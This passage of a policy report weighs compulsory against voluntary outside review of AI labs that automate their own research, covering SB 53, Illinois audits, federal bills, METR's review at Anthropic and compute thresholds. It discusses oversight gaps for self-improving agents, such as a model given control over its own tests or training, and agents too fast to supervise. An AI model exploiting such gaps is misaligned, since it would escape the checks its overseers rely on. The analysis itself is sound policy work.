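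Compulsory review would improve verification only if the law provides for it. SB 53 doesn't, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), so enforcement relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A law granting a right to Anthropic's records could have let METR work without the company's agreement to each request, and let officials read the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report. METR would still have had to guess how fast the research would have gone without AI.

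Whether compulsory review happens early enough depends on how legislators write the law. A duty that starts at public release comes too late for automated research, even if it is compulsory. SB 53's quarterly summaries come earlier, but Illinois's annual audits are slow for this field. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between audits, and if it doubles every 89 days, it grows about 17-fold. SB 53's phrase "substantially modified" is also a problem for an agent that changes every day, because no single change may be substantial.

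A law could improve measurement by making every laboratory calculate AI's share of research in the same way and keep records. Laboratories then couldn't drop a metric that had become awkward. But once a figure can trigger a penalty or a pause, they have more reason to dispute it or to keep it just below the limit. Legislators would also have to choose a definition of that share now, while METR and Anthropic still disagree about how to interpret the same evidence.

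A mandate could make the shortage of reviewers worse, because every covered laboratory would need one at the same time. Mondaq reported that early in 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, California's emergency office still had no official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its programme and specifies no budget. A regulator would also have to deal with the volume of agents' work. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the September hearing that agents often do too much for people to supervise in detail.

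### The case for staying voluntary

Dean Ball doubts that policymakers could design sound standards now, and writes in Hyperdimensional that an attempt would probably make laboratories' practices worse. He also expects that more advanced AI will soon change which standards are technically possible and desirable, so a detailed rule could be out of date before it took effect. The timetable in Illinois supports his point about speed. The state's first audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and a trend that doubles every four months would grow more than twentyfold in that time.

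Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, makes a related argument. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes him as saying that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. That is probably true, but Congress often leaves technical details to agencies and independent experts. Ball's argument is stronger because it applies to those experts too.

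Even so, Ball's doubts are a much weaker objection to a duty to keep records and let someone check them. He thinks the lack of any check on compliance is a more serious weakness in SB 53 and the RAISE Act than the lack of detailed rules, and he favours private audits. He compares the present system to a law that requires companies to publish their accounts but provides no auditors. Ball was working at OpenAI by November 2026, but he had made this argument in February.

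Opponents of mandates also fear losing ground to foreign developers, especially in China. How much ground a laboratory would lose depends on whether the review must finish before its own staff can use the new model. If staff can use the model during the review, each release comes 30 days late, but research continues and the delay doesn't build up. If they must wait, and each model helps build the next, a 90-day cycle becomes a 120-day one, and the laboratory produces about three generations a year instead of four.

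The review from which the public would learn most about a self-improving system could therefore also be the greatest disadvantage in competition with China. Reviewers can reduce that disadvantage by reading records while the research continues, as METR did for 11 weeks at Anthropic. A compulsory wait would then be necessary only for larger steps, such as giving a model control over its own tests or training.

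### Voluntary practice that becomes law

Legislators can also wait until a practice is common and then make it compulsory, as the American government has begun to do with DNA screening. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write and publish safety frameworks, and California made this a legal duty in September 2025 with SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce.

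California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS compared the state bills and found that those close to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

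The first year of SB 53 partly supports this approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November, credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois, although New York's legislature had passed a first version before SB 53 was signed. The report presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also lists what California still needs, including stronger evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. These needs matter most for reviewing automated AI research.

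The year also exposed a weakness in requiring companies to keep their own promises, because companies can rewrite them. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law requires a company to report such a change within 30 days, but not to keep the old promise. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under the law, people argued online about whether the company had followed its own safety policy. Hyperdimensional notes that nobody had the job of settling the dispute.

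Requirements for outside audits have taken longer to become law than requirements to publish frameworks. California's legislators added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed them, but Illinois adopted them a year later. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that audits could return in California under its next governor. He has since won a seat in Congress, where he wants independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

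If the pattern continues, the reviews that METR and others now carry out at Anthropic and OpenAI could become the model for a later law. Companies and reviewers therefore have a reason to set good terms now. But companies could also be tempted to limit their voluntary reviews so that any later law requires little of them.

### Developers outside any scheme

Voluntary agreements and American laws have little effect on research in other countries. The US government can regulate the sale of a foreign model in the United States, but it has no right to inspect the laboratory that built it. Khanna wants a treaty with China that bans self-improving AI and lets the two countries monitor frontier laboratories. Each government would then have to trust inspectors with the kind of research secrets that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish. So far, the two countries have agreed only to talk about AI risks.

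Compulsory review would be hard to enforce on open-weight models after release, because anyone can download the weights. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats publishing a model as deployment, so an American developer would have to take part in the programme first, but nobody can recall the copies after publication. The bill also covers people who substantially modify an advanced system, though officials have no practical way to know who is doing that on a private computer.

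Small groups mostly fall below the legal thresholds. If the graphics processor in one of Fan and colleagues' weight-editing sessions performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for four hours, the total would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a seven-millionth of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold low enough to include such work would also cover much ordinary university research, and no regulator could review it all.

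Groups that build agents on a commercial model are easier to reach, because the company that runs the model can see how they use it. Ganesan's Infinity Machine, for example, ran on Anthropic's models. A law could require such companies to report customers whose agents appear to be improving themselves quickly, much as the new screening policy requires DNA suppliers to report suspicious orders. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would still escape notice.
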